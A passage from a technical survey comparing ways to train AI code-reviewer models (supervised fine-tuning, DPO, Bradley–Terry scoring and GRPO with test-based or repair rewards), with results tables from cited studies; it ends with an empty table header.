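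Gandhi and colleagues report an overall improvement of 5.6% to 16.0% over having no reviewer. These are percentage points, so the relative gains are much larger. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the success rate rose 16.0 points, from 21.6% to 37.6%, a relative increase of 74%. That result came from the 8-billion-parameter reviewer, which had no DPO training because the researchers lacked the computing resources. The largest gain for the reviewer with DPO was 14.4 points, with GPT-OSS-120B. Still, the smaller reviewer with DPO beat the larger one without it for four of the six agents.

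Without a reviewer, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted its work within the step limit in only 36% of runs, compared with 83% when the larger reviewer advised it. The advice therefore helped partly by getting the agent to finish, which a reviewer can't do when it only chooses among finished patches.

The method of making preference pairs is easier to transfer. A team can sample several reviews from its own fine-tuned reviewer and keep only pairs in which one is clearly better. For patch selection, test results can determine which verdict is right, so the team needs a judge only to choose among reviews with the right verdict.

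### Pairs that differ only where the reviewer was wrong

Two sampled reviews of the same patch usually differ in much more than the verdict. One may be longer, or mention a style problem that the other leaves out. DPO treats all these differences as part of the preference, so the reviewer may learn to write longer reviews instead of more accurate ones.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, avoid this by editing the rejected review to make the preferred one. Their reviewer checks whether a text follows a list of instructions, and gives an explanation and a yes-or-no judgement for each. Suppose a text should be under 100 words, mention a price and use a formal tone, and the reviewer misjudges only the price. The researchers keep the sections on length and tone, and replace the section on price with a correct one from another of the reviewer's attempts.

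This helps because the DPO loss then depends mostly on the section about the price. A review's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so text that the two reviews share before the edit cancels exactly in the margin. Shared text after the edit doesn't cancel exactly, because it follows different words, but its contribution should be small.

Wen and colleagues compared this with other ways of training the same 14-billion-parameter model. They measured accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over followed and broken instructions. Across four benchmarks, the mean was 0.865 with edited pairs, 0.805 with ordinary DPO pairs and 0.819 with SFT on all the data, so ordinary DPO was no better than leaving out the preference stage. The mean was 0.826 when the replacement sections came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of the reviewer's own attempts,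 so using text that the reviewer would naturally write also helped.

These results are about following instructions, and the correct judgements came from a majority vote among DeepSeek-R1's answers. For code, test results could naturally replace that vote. A review could judge separately whether a patch fixes the bug and whether it keeps older features working. The fail-to-pass tests would label the first judgement, and the pass-to-pass tests would label the second. If the reviewer gets only the second judgement wrong, the team can replace just that section of the review.

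The method is harder to apply to a review with a single verdict. Changing only the last word from "correct" to "incorrect" produces a review whose reasoning contradicts its conclusion.

### Labelling a review by the repair it leads to

A review can also be judged by whether it leads to working code. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-F+*, collected feedback on novices' programs and a revised program based on each piece of feedback. They accepted the feedback if the revised program passed its unit tests and GPT-4 scored the feedback at least 4 out of 5 on average across seven qualities, such as clarity and completeness. They rejected the rest, which produced 6,284 pairs.

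The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, which wrote both the feedback and the repair. On novice programs, the share of repairs that passed was 8.4% before training, 10.9% after ordinary DPO and 14.2% after DPO-F+, which adds the output of a separate scoring model to the DPO loss. However, the training and test programs all addressed the same three introductory problems. After similar DPO-F+ training on repository issues, the model solved 20 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15 after ordinary DPO and 6 before training. Because the same model wrote the feedback and the repair, these results don't show whether it became better at finding faults or at writing code.

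### The Bradley–Terry loss

A scoring model doesn't need written reviews. It reads one program at a time and returns a number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model converts the scores of two programs for the same task into the probability that the first is better:

$$P(y_w \text{ is better than } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

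If the correct program scores 1.5 and the incorrect one 0.3, the probability is σ(1.2), or 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.46. The DPO loss has the same form, with β times the log-probability ratio in place of the score.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the model cannot reduce it by lowering both scores equally when a task is hard. This removes the shortcut described earlier, in which a reviewer predicts an issue's difficulty instead of a patch's quality.

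The disadvantage is that the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the score of every program for one task doesn't change the loss, so a score of 2 may be good on one task and poor on another. A developer can use the scores to rank eight patches for the same bug, but not to judge whether the best one is likely to be correct. A team that also wants to reject batches where even the best patch is probably wrong needs to calibrate the scores separately or use a reviewer trained on yes-or-no labels.

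### Learning from commits and revisions

Execution labels can provide program pairs only for code that a team can run, and tests rarely measure qualities such as readability. Two projects have therefore used changes to code as training data, assuming that a revised program is usually better than the original.

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained reviewers called CodeFavor. They took 20,641 pairs of programs from GitHub commits, which a Llama model had rewritten to bring out the main change. For another 41,595 pairs, a small Llama model wrote programs and a larger one criticised and revised them. A CodeFavor reviewer reads both programs together, along with a criterion such as security, and either answers "A" or "B" or writes out its judgement. The researchers trained it without the Bradley–Terry loss, and used each pair in both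 orders so that it wouldn't favour whichever program came first.

On a benchmark of 1,364 pairs, the training improved average accuracy on correctness, efficiency and security by up to 28.8% in relative terms. The largest gain was for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, whose average rose from 60.1% to 77.4%. Most of that gain came from security, where the untrained model often declined to choose.

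Accuracy at judging correctness improved much less. The four main CodeFavor models chose the correct program in 57% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The best general-purpose model scored 68.9%, and a majority vote of three developers scored 84.9%. The developers did worse on security, at 59.7%, because they judged most pairs equally secure. Human preferences are therefore a poor source of labels for some qualities, such as security.

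Comments in the code also misled the reviewers. Liu and colleagues normally removed them. When they left comments in the test programs, one reviewer's accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suggest that plausible comments can make faulty code look right.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built a larger collection and trained scoring models with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained first on about 110,000 general preference pairs, then on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages. These pairs came from commits, programming contests and code with deliberately inserted bugs. Each pair compares two programs on one of five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. The prompt usually names the quality to judge.

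The researchers added two terms to the loss. The first is an SFT term that trains the model to write the preferred program as well as score it. The second is meant to keep the two scores in a pair centred on zero, but the formula as printed does this only if the term's coefficient is negative.

The table shows how often each model picked the better program from a pair. The same team built the benchmark, which has about 8,900 pairs. Athene-RM-70B was the best earlier model on average, and AceCodeRM-32B is a code reviewer trained on test results.

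| Reviewer | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |

The lead over earlier models is largest on qualities other than correctness. Part of the lead probably comes from the similarity between the training and test data, since the team extracted commits for both with the same method, though the benchmark uses different repositories and later commits.

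The full 8-billion-parameter model, trained on several qualities together, outperformed every model trained on only one, even on that one quality. Naming the quality in the prompt gave slightly higher average accuracy (89.8%) than listing all five (88.2%) or using a model trained without such prompts (87.9%).

A reviewer can be accurate on pairs but less reliable at picking the best of several solutions. If it is right in 94% of comparisons and its errors are independent, it will rank one correct patch above seven incorrect ones only about 65% of the time. Many of the benchmark's pairs are also versions of a program before and after a human fix, whereas a selector compares several attempts by the same coder. Paul and colleagues found that most earlier models did poorly on a set of 37 pairs in which the worse program passed many but not all of its tests. The larger Themis models did better,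 but the set is small.

Scores for qualities other than correctness are most useful for choosing among patches that are probably correct. Adding all five scores together could make a selector pick a tidy patch that doesn't fix the bug.

### When DPO makes the preferred output less likely

DPO rewards a larger gap between the log-probabilities of the two outputs, and this gap can grow even if the preferred output becomes less likely. In the example above, the preferred review's log-probability rose by 4 and the rejected one's fell by 6. If they had fallen by 5 and 15 instead, the margin would still be 10 and the loss 0.31. But the preferred review would be about 150 times less likely than before, and the lost probability would have gone to other outputs, which may be worse than both.

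This probably happens more often when the two programs in a pair are similar. Two programs for one task often contain the same lines in almost the same context, so training that lowers the probability of those lines in the rejected program can also lower it in the preferred one.

Adding an SFT term counteracts this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

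With λ = 0.1, the new term lowers the loss by 0.4 when the preferred output's log-probability rises by 4 and increases it by 0.5 when the log-probability falls by 5, so the two cases no longer have the same loss.

The clearest evidence comes from models that write code. *CodeLutra* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten programs per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ran them, and paired correct programs with incorrect ones. It trained the model on these pairs using DPO with an SFT term, and repeated the process for several rounds. *RefineCoder* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), using pairs ranked by a language model and a check that the code runs. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no frozen copy of the model.

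| Coder and benchmark | Before | DPO alone | With an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLutra, Spider | 59.3% | 17.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLutra, DS-1000 (data science) | 28.2% | 12.4% | 48.6% |
| RefineCoder, HumanEval | 85.4% | 61.0% | 86.6% |
| RefineCoder, MBPP (basic Python) | 79.4% | 60.6% | 81.7% |

In all four cases, DPO alone made the coder worse, and the method with an SFT term improved it. The RefineCoder comparison is less direct, because ORPO differs from DPO in more than the SFT term. The incorrect programs also helped, since the coder's performance barely changed when Tao and colleagues trained it only on its own correct programs.

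Reviewers may be less vulnerable than coders, because a coder has to produce a complete working program, while a reviewer can word a review in many ways and still reach the right verdict. Gandhi and colleagues used a DPO loss with no SFT term, and their reviewer still improved with all six agents. Wen and colleagues also left out the SFT term, even though their edited pairs were very similar. *Aletheia* provides a more direct test, since it includes code reviewers trained with DPO.

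A team can check for the problem by tracking the log-probability of preferred reviews on a held-out set during training. If that log-probability falls steadily, or the reviews become garbled, the team should add an SFT term or stop earlier. A scoring model can't fail in quite this way because it outputs a score instead of a written review.

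## Reinforcement learning with test results as the reward

SFT and DPO train a reviewer on reviews collected beforehand. In RL, the reviewer learns from reviews it writes during training, so nobody has to write or rank reviews in advance.

### One GRPO step

The date parser patch from earlier fails its tests because it crashes on an empty string. In one step of GRPO, the reviewer writes eight reviews of this patch without seeing the test result. It calls the patch incorrect in six reviews and correct in two. A program finds the verdict in each review and compares it with the execution label. The six reviews that match the label get a reward of +1, and the other two get −1.

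GRPO then converts each reward r into an advantage, which measures how much better the review did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the group's mean reward, (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, about 0.87. Each correct review has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.87, or about +0.58, and each incorrect one has an advantage of (−1 − 0.5)/0.87, or about −1.73.

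The update makes every token of the six right reviews more likely and every token of the two wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To avoid large changes, GRPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and its objective doesn't reward pushing that ratio beyond a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Many teams also penalize the model for drifting too far from the one they started with.

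Only differences in reward within the group matter, so rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as +1 and −1. If all eight verdicts are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reviewer learns nothing. The same happens if all eight are wrong, so the reviewer can't learn from a patch it always misjudges. Such uniform groups become more common as the reviewer improves. If each verdict is independently right 75% of the time, 10% of groups are uniform, but at 95% accuracy, 66% are.

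The normalisation also gives the rarer outcome more weight, which makes wrong labels more harmful. Suppose a faulty test had rejected a correct patch, and six of the eight reviews rightly accepted it. The six correct reviews would each get an advantage of −0.58, and the two mistaken ones would each get +1.73.

### Paying for the right verdict

Hu and Chong used this reward to train a 30-billion-parameter model to review agent trajectories. They began with SFT on GPT-5.5's reviews, then ran GRPO with groups of eight on the other 91% of their training data, which had test results but no written reviews. One pass took about 533 hours on 128 processors.

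The reviewer's accuracy on new issues rose from 66% after SFT to 78% after RL. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting more of the successful trajectories (85%, up from 67%). The reviewer still accepted 36% of the failed ones, down only slightly from 38%. On the test issues from R2E-Gym, its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 68% it would have scored by always answering "correct".

The reward also depends on a program finding the verdict in the response. Before any training, 9.6% of the model's responses broke the required format. Hu and Chong's rule gives such a response −1, the same as a wrong verdict. SFT taught the model the format before RL began, so the reviewer didn't have to learn it early in RL.

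Guessing is a less visible problem. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess earns the full reward half the time. A reviewer that can't tell whether a patch is correct therefore does better by guessing than by answering "unsure", which counts as wrong. Lucky guesses also earn the same reward as careful reviews, which adds noise to every update.

### Judging four patches at once

*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the effect of guessing with a reviewer called R4P. R4P reads an issue and four patches together, reasons about them, and lists the ones it considers correct. The reward is the share of the four patches that it judges correctly, or 0 if it gives no answer in the required format. A training group can contain from zero to four correct patches, so the reviewer can't assume that exactly one is right.

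Random guessing still earns 0.5 on average, but a guess now rarely does as well as a careful review. If a careful review judges each patch correctly 90% of the time and a guess 50%, the careful review gets the higher reward in 45% of comparisons on a single patch and ties in 50%. On four patches, if the judgements are independent, it gets the higher reward in 83% of comparisons and ties in 13%.

To build the training set, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write six patches for each SWE-Gym task. About 30% passed. The team combined the patches into 7,599 groups of four with a more even mix of passing and failing patches, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on them using GRPO, without an SFT stage. They also tried RL on single patches, but training was unstable.

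They tested R4P on 1,340 patches that four other coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. About half of these patches were correct.

| Reviewer | Patches judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, one patch at a time | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, four at a time | 61.9% |
| R4P, four at a time | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, four at a time | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, four at a time | 76.2% |

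Reading four patches together helped even without training, probably because each patch gives context for the others. If three patches change a function that the fourth leaves alone, the reviewer has a reason to look at that function. Models judging one patch at a time also accepted too many bad ones.

R4P got all four verdicts right in 41.8% of groups, compared with 41.5% for GPT-5. This figure may be too high, because the formula printed in the paper checks only how many patches the reviewer accepted, not which ones.

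To test selection, Xu and colleagues sampled 16 patches per task from their own coding agent, Mini-SE. R4P evaluated them in groups of four, discarded those it classified as wrong, and then picked the most promising of the rest. This raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 26.2% for a single attempt to 32.8%. They don't report the share of tasks with at least one correct patch among the 16, so it is unclear how close R4P comes to a perfect selector.

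R4P also gave the same verdict in all 32 samples for 88.8% of patches. If its accuracy on those patches was about 72% too, it misjudged about 28% of them every time. A majority vote wouldn't correct these errors. More GRPO on similar patches wouldn't either, because a verdict that never varies has no effect on the advantages.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward based only on the verdict ignores the rest of the review. One of Xu and colleagues' own examples shows what this allows. The issue concerns how Django, a Python web framework, loads middleware, the components that process each web request. Before loading a component, Django converts a shared object, the handler, into the form the component needs. If the component then turns out to be unused, Django keeps the converted handler, which can break the next component.

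Two of the four patches fix this by storing the converted handler separately until the component has loaded. The other two load the component before converting the handler, so the component gets the handler in the wrong form. R4P accepted both correct patches and one of the wrong ones, which would earn a reward of 0.75.

The model did reject the other wrong patch, but for the wrong reason. Its review gets the order of the two steps backwards and describes the change as good, then rejects the patch for lacking an "else" block, which one of the correct patches also lacks. In training, this reasoning would have earned the same credit as an accurate explanation.

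Three papers on models that judge general answers, not code, try to reward the reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only when the verdict is right and a second model approves the reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the model's reasons match those people gave. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses preference training on pairs of judgements that reach the same correct verdict but differ in how well they support it. All three need a source of judgement besides the correct verdict, such as another model or human explanations.

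Code offers another check. A coder can revise the program using the review, and the tests can show whether the revision works.

### Paying for a successful repair

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reviewer called CTRL with this reward. A coder model writes a program, CTRL reviews it, and the coder revises the program. The reward is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Each review contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, but the prompt forbids CTRL from giving the solution directly. The coder and CTRL both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and training changed only CTRL's weights.

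Training has two stages. In the first, the model writes reviews with the help of a hint based on the test results. If a program fails only some tests, the hint gives an input, the expected output and the actual output. If it fails every test, the hint is to suggest starting over. The researchers then remove the hints and fine-tune the reviewer to write the same reviews without them. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coder's success rate after one revision was 8.36% both before and after the reviewer was fine-tuned. The fine-tuned reviewer helped the coder repair more failing programs but also led it to break more working ones.

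The second stage is RL with the repair reward, on 18,820 programming problems. This reward is very noisy because it depends on the coder's luck as well as the review. Suppose a good review leads to a working revision 30% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. If the coder revises once after each, the good review gets a higher reward 27% of the time, the poor one does 7% of the time, and they tie 66% of the time.

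Xie and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL method that trains a second network to predict the reward. The predictions were unstable, which the researchers attribute to a review's value depending on all of its parts together. They switched to GRPO, which compares eight reviews of the same program instead of using a second network. This removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems, but chance still affects the rewards, and hard problems often give no signal because all eight revisions fail. If each revision has a 5% chance of passing, this happens 66% of the time.

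The table shows the share of problems solved with the finished reviewer.

| Coder and benchmark | No review | One review | Five reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeContests | 7.9% | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 33.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 77.8% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.6% | 23.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.3% | 33.4% | 34.1% |
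| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.9% |

On CodeContests, CTRL helped even GPT-4o, a stronger coder than the one used in its training. By contrast, five rounds of GPT-4o's own reviews left its success rate unchanged at 20.6%. RL also made the reviews less harmful. After one review, the Qwen coder broke a working program on 0.85% of problems, compared with 3.03% when the reviewer had been trained with SFT alone.

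The gains on the other benchmarks were small. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 35.5% after five reviews from the untrained Qwen model, which was higher than the result with CTRL. CTRL's reviews also tended to lead to larger rewrites, and more of the resulting programs timed out (16.6% on LiveCodeBench, against 10.5% without a review).

For choosing among programs, CTRL's verdicts matter more than its advice, and RL with the repair reward barely improved them. On CodeContests, Xie and colleagues measured an F1, averaged over passing and failing programs, of 61.2% for the untrained model, 68.6% after SFT and 69.1% after RL. They also report a higher F1 for passing programs than for failing ones (93.2% against 45.0% after RL), but these labels are probably swapped. If only about 8% of the programs pass, as the table suggests, a reviewer can't score that high on passing programs and that low on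 failing ones.

CTRL's verdicts carry over to other tasks to some extent. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers in subjects including maths and general knowledge, CTRL was 64.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Combining the two rewards

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a repair reward can leave judgement weak. In its experiments on maths problems, a solver revised its answer after reading a review. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, the reviewer became too cautious and encouraged the solver to keep its answers, including wrong ones. A second reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. This made the reviewer too aggressive, and the solver abandoned more right answers. Each reward improved the reviewer's judgement of one kind of answer,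 right or wrong, and worsened its judgement of the other.

They solve this by training on verdicts first. In the second stage, the reward is 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter reviewer on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward | Correct after revision | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repair only (CTRL's method) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
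| Verdict only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both from the start | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Verdict first, then both | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The first two rewards led to almost the same number of correct revisions, but the reviewer trained on verdicts judged answers far more accurately. This is the clearest available evidence for preferring a verdict reward when the reviewer's job is to pick the best answer, although it comes from maths. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the repair-only run used a different RL algorithm and the two-stage run trained for longer than either stage alone.

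Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, applied the same idea to web pages. One 9-billion-parameter model writes a page, reviews its code and revises it. The review says whether the page meets each requirement, and browser tests supply the labels. The verdict reward is

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1$$

where the two terms are the reviewer's accuracy on failed and satisfied requirements. If a page meets eight of ten requirements, a reviewer that marks all ten as satisfied is 80% accurate, but D is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. This removes the incentive to give the more common answer every time. A review without readable verdicts gets the minimum reward, and the model makes no revision from it.

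The model revises the page three times after each review, and the repair reward is the average improvement. Averaging reduces the random variation that made CTRL's reward noisy, but it triples the number of revisions to generate and test.

Rewarding only verdicts for 15 updates, and then both verdicts and repairs, gave the best revised pages on both benchmarks, with scores of 41.5 on WebRise and 38.9 on WebGen-Bench. The scores were 40.5 and 33.2 with verdicts alone, 38.0 and 34.6 with repairs alone, and 39.5 and 33.2 with both rewards from the start. *RefCritic* (2025) also found that starting with verdicts helped.

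However, a revision can work even when the review didn't help. When Meng and colleagues trained the model to revise pages without a review, it still scored 40.0 on WebRise, only 1.5 points below the full method. Reviews mattered much more on WebGen-Bench, where the model trained without them scored 26.7. A team that uses a repair reward should therefore measure how often the coder succeeds without a review.

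### Using a reviewer to train a coder

A trained reviewer can also supply rewards for a coder when there are no tests. Xu and colleagues used R4P this way to train Mini-SE, an agent based on Qwen3-32B that can search and edit code but can't run it. The only reward was R4P's verdict on each patch. After training, Mini-SE solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt, which they report as a 10.0% improvement over the original model. R4P judges a patch in less than a second, while running the tests takes about 50 seconds. But Xu and colleagues didn't train the same agent with tests as the reward, so it isn't known how much R4P's mistakes lowered Mini-SE's score.

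They also point out that R4P's weights stay fixed while the coder changes. The coder may start writing patches unlike those R4P trained on, which would make R4P's scores less reliable.

*ExecuCritic* trains the coder and the reviewer together so that neither falls behind the other, but it still needs tests. Both use the same frozen 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with its own LoRA adapter. The coder writes eight programs for each problem, the tests label them, and the reviewer scores them. Only the coder learns by RL. A supervised loss on the same programs trains the reviewer to predict the test result, score passing programs at least 0.2 above failing ones, and name the type of failure.

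The coder's advantage combines the test results with the reviewer's scores:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

A_i is the usual GRPO advantage computed from the test results, S_i is the reviewer's score normalised the same way, and α is 0.5. ρ is the rank correlation between the scores and the test results within the group, so the scores get more weight when they agree with the tests.

Suppose two of four programs pass, and the reviewer gives the passing ones 0.9 and 0.6 and the failing ones 0.5 and 0.2. The tests alone give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. ρ is about 0.89, and the combined advantages are about +1.63, +1.09, −1.09 and −1.63, so the coder learns more from the passing program scored 0.9 than from the one scored 0.6.

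If the scores have no relation to the test results, ρ is near zero and the reviewer has almost no influence. If they rank the programs backwards, ρ is negative and the formula reverses the scores. If all the programs fail, the correlation is undefined. Treating it as zero would leave the coder with no signal on its hardest problems, where the test results alone provide none.

The full system averaged 48.3% on six programming benchmarks and solved 18.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, while GRPO without a reviewer scored 44.9% and 14.6%. Part of the gain comes from what the reviewer does after training, when it chooses which programs to run and sends comments back to the coder if they fail. Limiting the system to one round of this reduced the benchmark average to 46.9%. Removing the reviewer's scores from the coder's training reduced the average to 45.2%. Keeping the scores but always using them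 at full strength (ρ fixed at 1) gave 46.0%, so most of their benefit depended on checking them against the tests.

The evidence on the reviewer's own accuracy is less clear. The reviewer's reported AUC is 0.728, and the reported rank correlation between its scores and the test results is 0.71. For pass-or-fail results, if the AUC is 0.728, the rank correlation on the same programs can be at most about 0.4, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different set of programs.

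## How the three training methods compare

RL produced the most accurate reviewers in the best-controlled comparison of the three methods. It was much more accurate than preference optimisation for small models but only modestly more accurate for larger ones, where it also cost about five times as much. SFT on stored reviews produced the least accurate reviewers at every model size. SFT did better in other studies, particularly when a stronger model wrote the reviews, and in one of those studies RL made a reviewer much worse.

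### A controlled comparison

Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared the three methods using reviewer models that pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. They built the lists from 4,903 competition problems with about 25 tests each. Random choice scores 32.1%.

The training set has 50,000 lists of programs written by small coding models, and the lists contain no near misses. The researchers tested the reviewers on four sets of lists built from other problems. The held-out set resembles the training lists, the stronger-coder set has programs by models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and the near-miss set is the one described earlier. The misleading set adds false claims to the held-out lists, such as a note that a wrong program is the competition's official solution, or a comment that a correct program contains an error.

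The reviewers had 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters. Those in the main comparison started from the same family of DeepSeek-trained Qwen models as the *DARS* reviewers. Every run made 781 updates with a batch size of 64. The training methods differed mainly in whether the reviewer kept writing new reviews during training, and whether it learned from wrong reviews as well as right ones.

In GRPO training, the reviewer writes 16 reviews of each list of programs. Each review gets a reward of 1 if it names the correct program, 0 if it names another, and −1 if its answer is in the wrong format. More elaborate rewards, based on scores from 0 to 10, gave slightly lower accuracy at 7 billion parameters.

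DPO learns from both right and wrong reviews, but only those written before training. The researchers sampled 100 reviews of each list from models of the three sizes and paired right reviews with wrong ones.

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) trains the reviewer only on its own correct reviews, using up to five per list. The reviewer writes new reviews after every update. In the SFT described earlier, a teacher writes the reviews instead.

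An extra experiment in the appendix is closer to SFT on a teacher's correct blind reviews. It fine-tunes each model on the correct reviews from the stored DPO data, which were written by models that hadn't seen the answer. However, those models were the same kind as the reviewers, not a much stronger teacher.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four test sets.

| Method | New reviews during training | Learns from wrong reviews | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
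|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| DPO | No | Yes | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| RAFT | Yes | No | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| SFT | No | No | 18.7% | 39.9% | 58.6% |

DPO trails GRPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.2 at 7 billion and 6.7 at 14 billion. RAFT trails GRPO by 12 to 13 points at every size, with an average of 12.6.

The wrong reviews were valuable training material. SFT and DPO used the same stored reviews, but DPO also used the wrong ones, and it scored about 15 points higher than SFT with the two larger models. New reviews also helped, though less as the models grew. RAFT beat SFT by 13.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 8.6 at 14 billion. These differences are only rough estimates of how much the wrong reviews and the new reviews each helped, because the methods also use different loss functions and learning rates.

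RAFT was sensitive to how many correct reviews it used. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 51.2% accuracy when trained on all of them and 67.2% when trained on at most five per list. Easy lists produce far more correct reviews than hard ones, so without a cap, reviews of easy lists dominate the training data. Even with the cap, the larger models' rewards stopped rising during training and sometimes fell.

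The gap between RAFT and GRPO may not appear on every task. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers performed nearly as well as GRPO. Those studies trained models to solve problems rather than to review solutions.

### Reviews that never reach a verdict

At 1.5 billion parameters, the DPO reviewer gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. It often kept writing without reaching a verdict, and a missing verdict counted as a mistake, so its score fell below chance.

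Dividing each reviewer's accuracy by its share of readable verdicts gives about 49% for DPO and 45% for GRPO. This suggests that the small DPO reviewer's main problem was failing to finish its reviews. It doesn't show that DPO is the better judge, because the DPO reviewer may have finished mostly on lists of two programs, where a guess is right half the time. Sampling eight reviews per list and taking the most common verdict helped the DPO reviewer a lot, mainly because it made getting a readable verdict more likely.

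RAFT had the same problem, but less severely. Its reviews had readable verdicts 73% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 85% at 7 billion. The smallest SFT reviewer also scored below chance, which suggests the same cause. At 14 billion parameters, the DPO reviewer's verdicts were readable 99% of the time.

### Where GRPO's lead comes from

The average hides large differences between the test sets. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter reviewers:

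| Test set | GRPO | DPO | RAFT | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 88.0% | 82.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% |
| Stronger coders | 83.7% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Misleading claims | 83.7% | 71.1% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| Near misses | 66.8% | 67.6% | 65.2% | 48.5% |

GRPO leads DPO by 5.5 points on lists like those in training, by 9.3 on programs from stronger coders and by 12.6 on misleading claims. On near misses, DPO is 0.7 points ahead, which is within the margin of error. At 7 billion parameters GRPO was 1.9 points ahead on near misses, and at 1.5 billion it was 17 points ahead because DPO so often failed to give a verdict.

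The extra resources GRPO needs therefore produce a reviewer that handles unfamiliar coders and false claims better but is no better at spotting subtle faults. This matters for patch selection, where the hard choices are often between a correct patch and a nearly correct one.

One possible explanation is that the training lists contained no near misses, so extra practice on them couldn't teach finer distinctions. Venkatkrishna and colleagues partly tested this by training 1.5-billion-parameter reviewers on an equal mixture of all four kinds of list. With GRPO, accuracy on near misses was 39.1%, slightly lower than the 40.7% from training on easy lists alone. Accuracy with the other methods also changed little. A model this small may not be able to learn the distinctions, so the question is still open for larger reviewers.

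The choice between GRPO and DPO made little difference in a more realistic test, in which the reviewers picked one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Only 276 of the problems had a correct program among the 16. At 14 billion parameters, the GRPO reviewer picked a correct program for 262 problems, the DPO reviewer for 251 and the RAFT reviewer for 246, while picking at random would solve about 165. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO and DPO differed by one problem.

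GRPO had a clearer advantage when the reviewers had to rank every program in a list. At 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation with the true pass rates was 0.52 for GRPO and 0.41 for both DPO and RAFT. Ranking the full list matters if a reviewer will supply rewards for training a coder.

GRPO also came first on all four test sets when the researchers repeated the comparison with Olmo 3, a different 7-billion-parameter model. It averaged 76.1%, and RAFT came second with 70.7%, narrowly ahead of DPO. The researchers didn't repeat any training run with a different random seed, so small differences, such as RAFT's lead over DPO, may be due to chance in training.

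### What the methods cost

The table gives the training cost per update and the average accuracy for each method. The cost for DPO includes creating the preference pairs. The cost of GRPO depends heavily on how long the reviewer is allowed to reason before it answers.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
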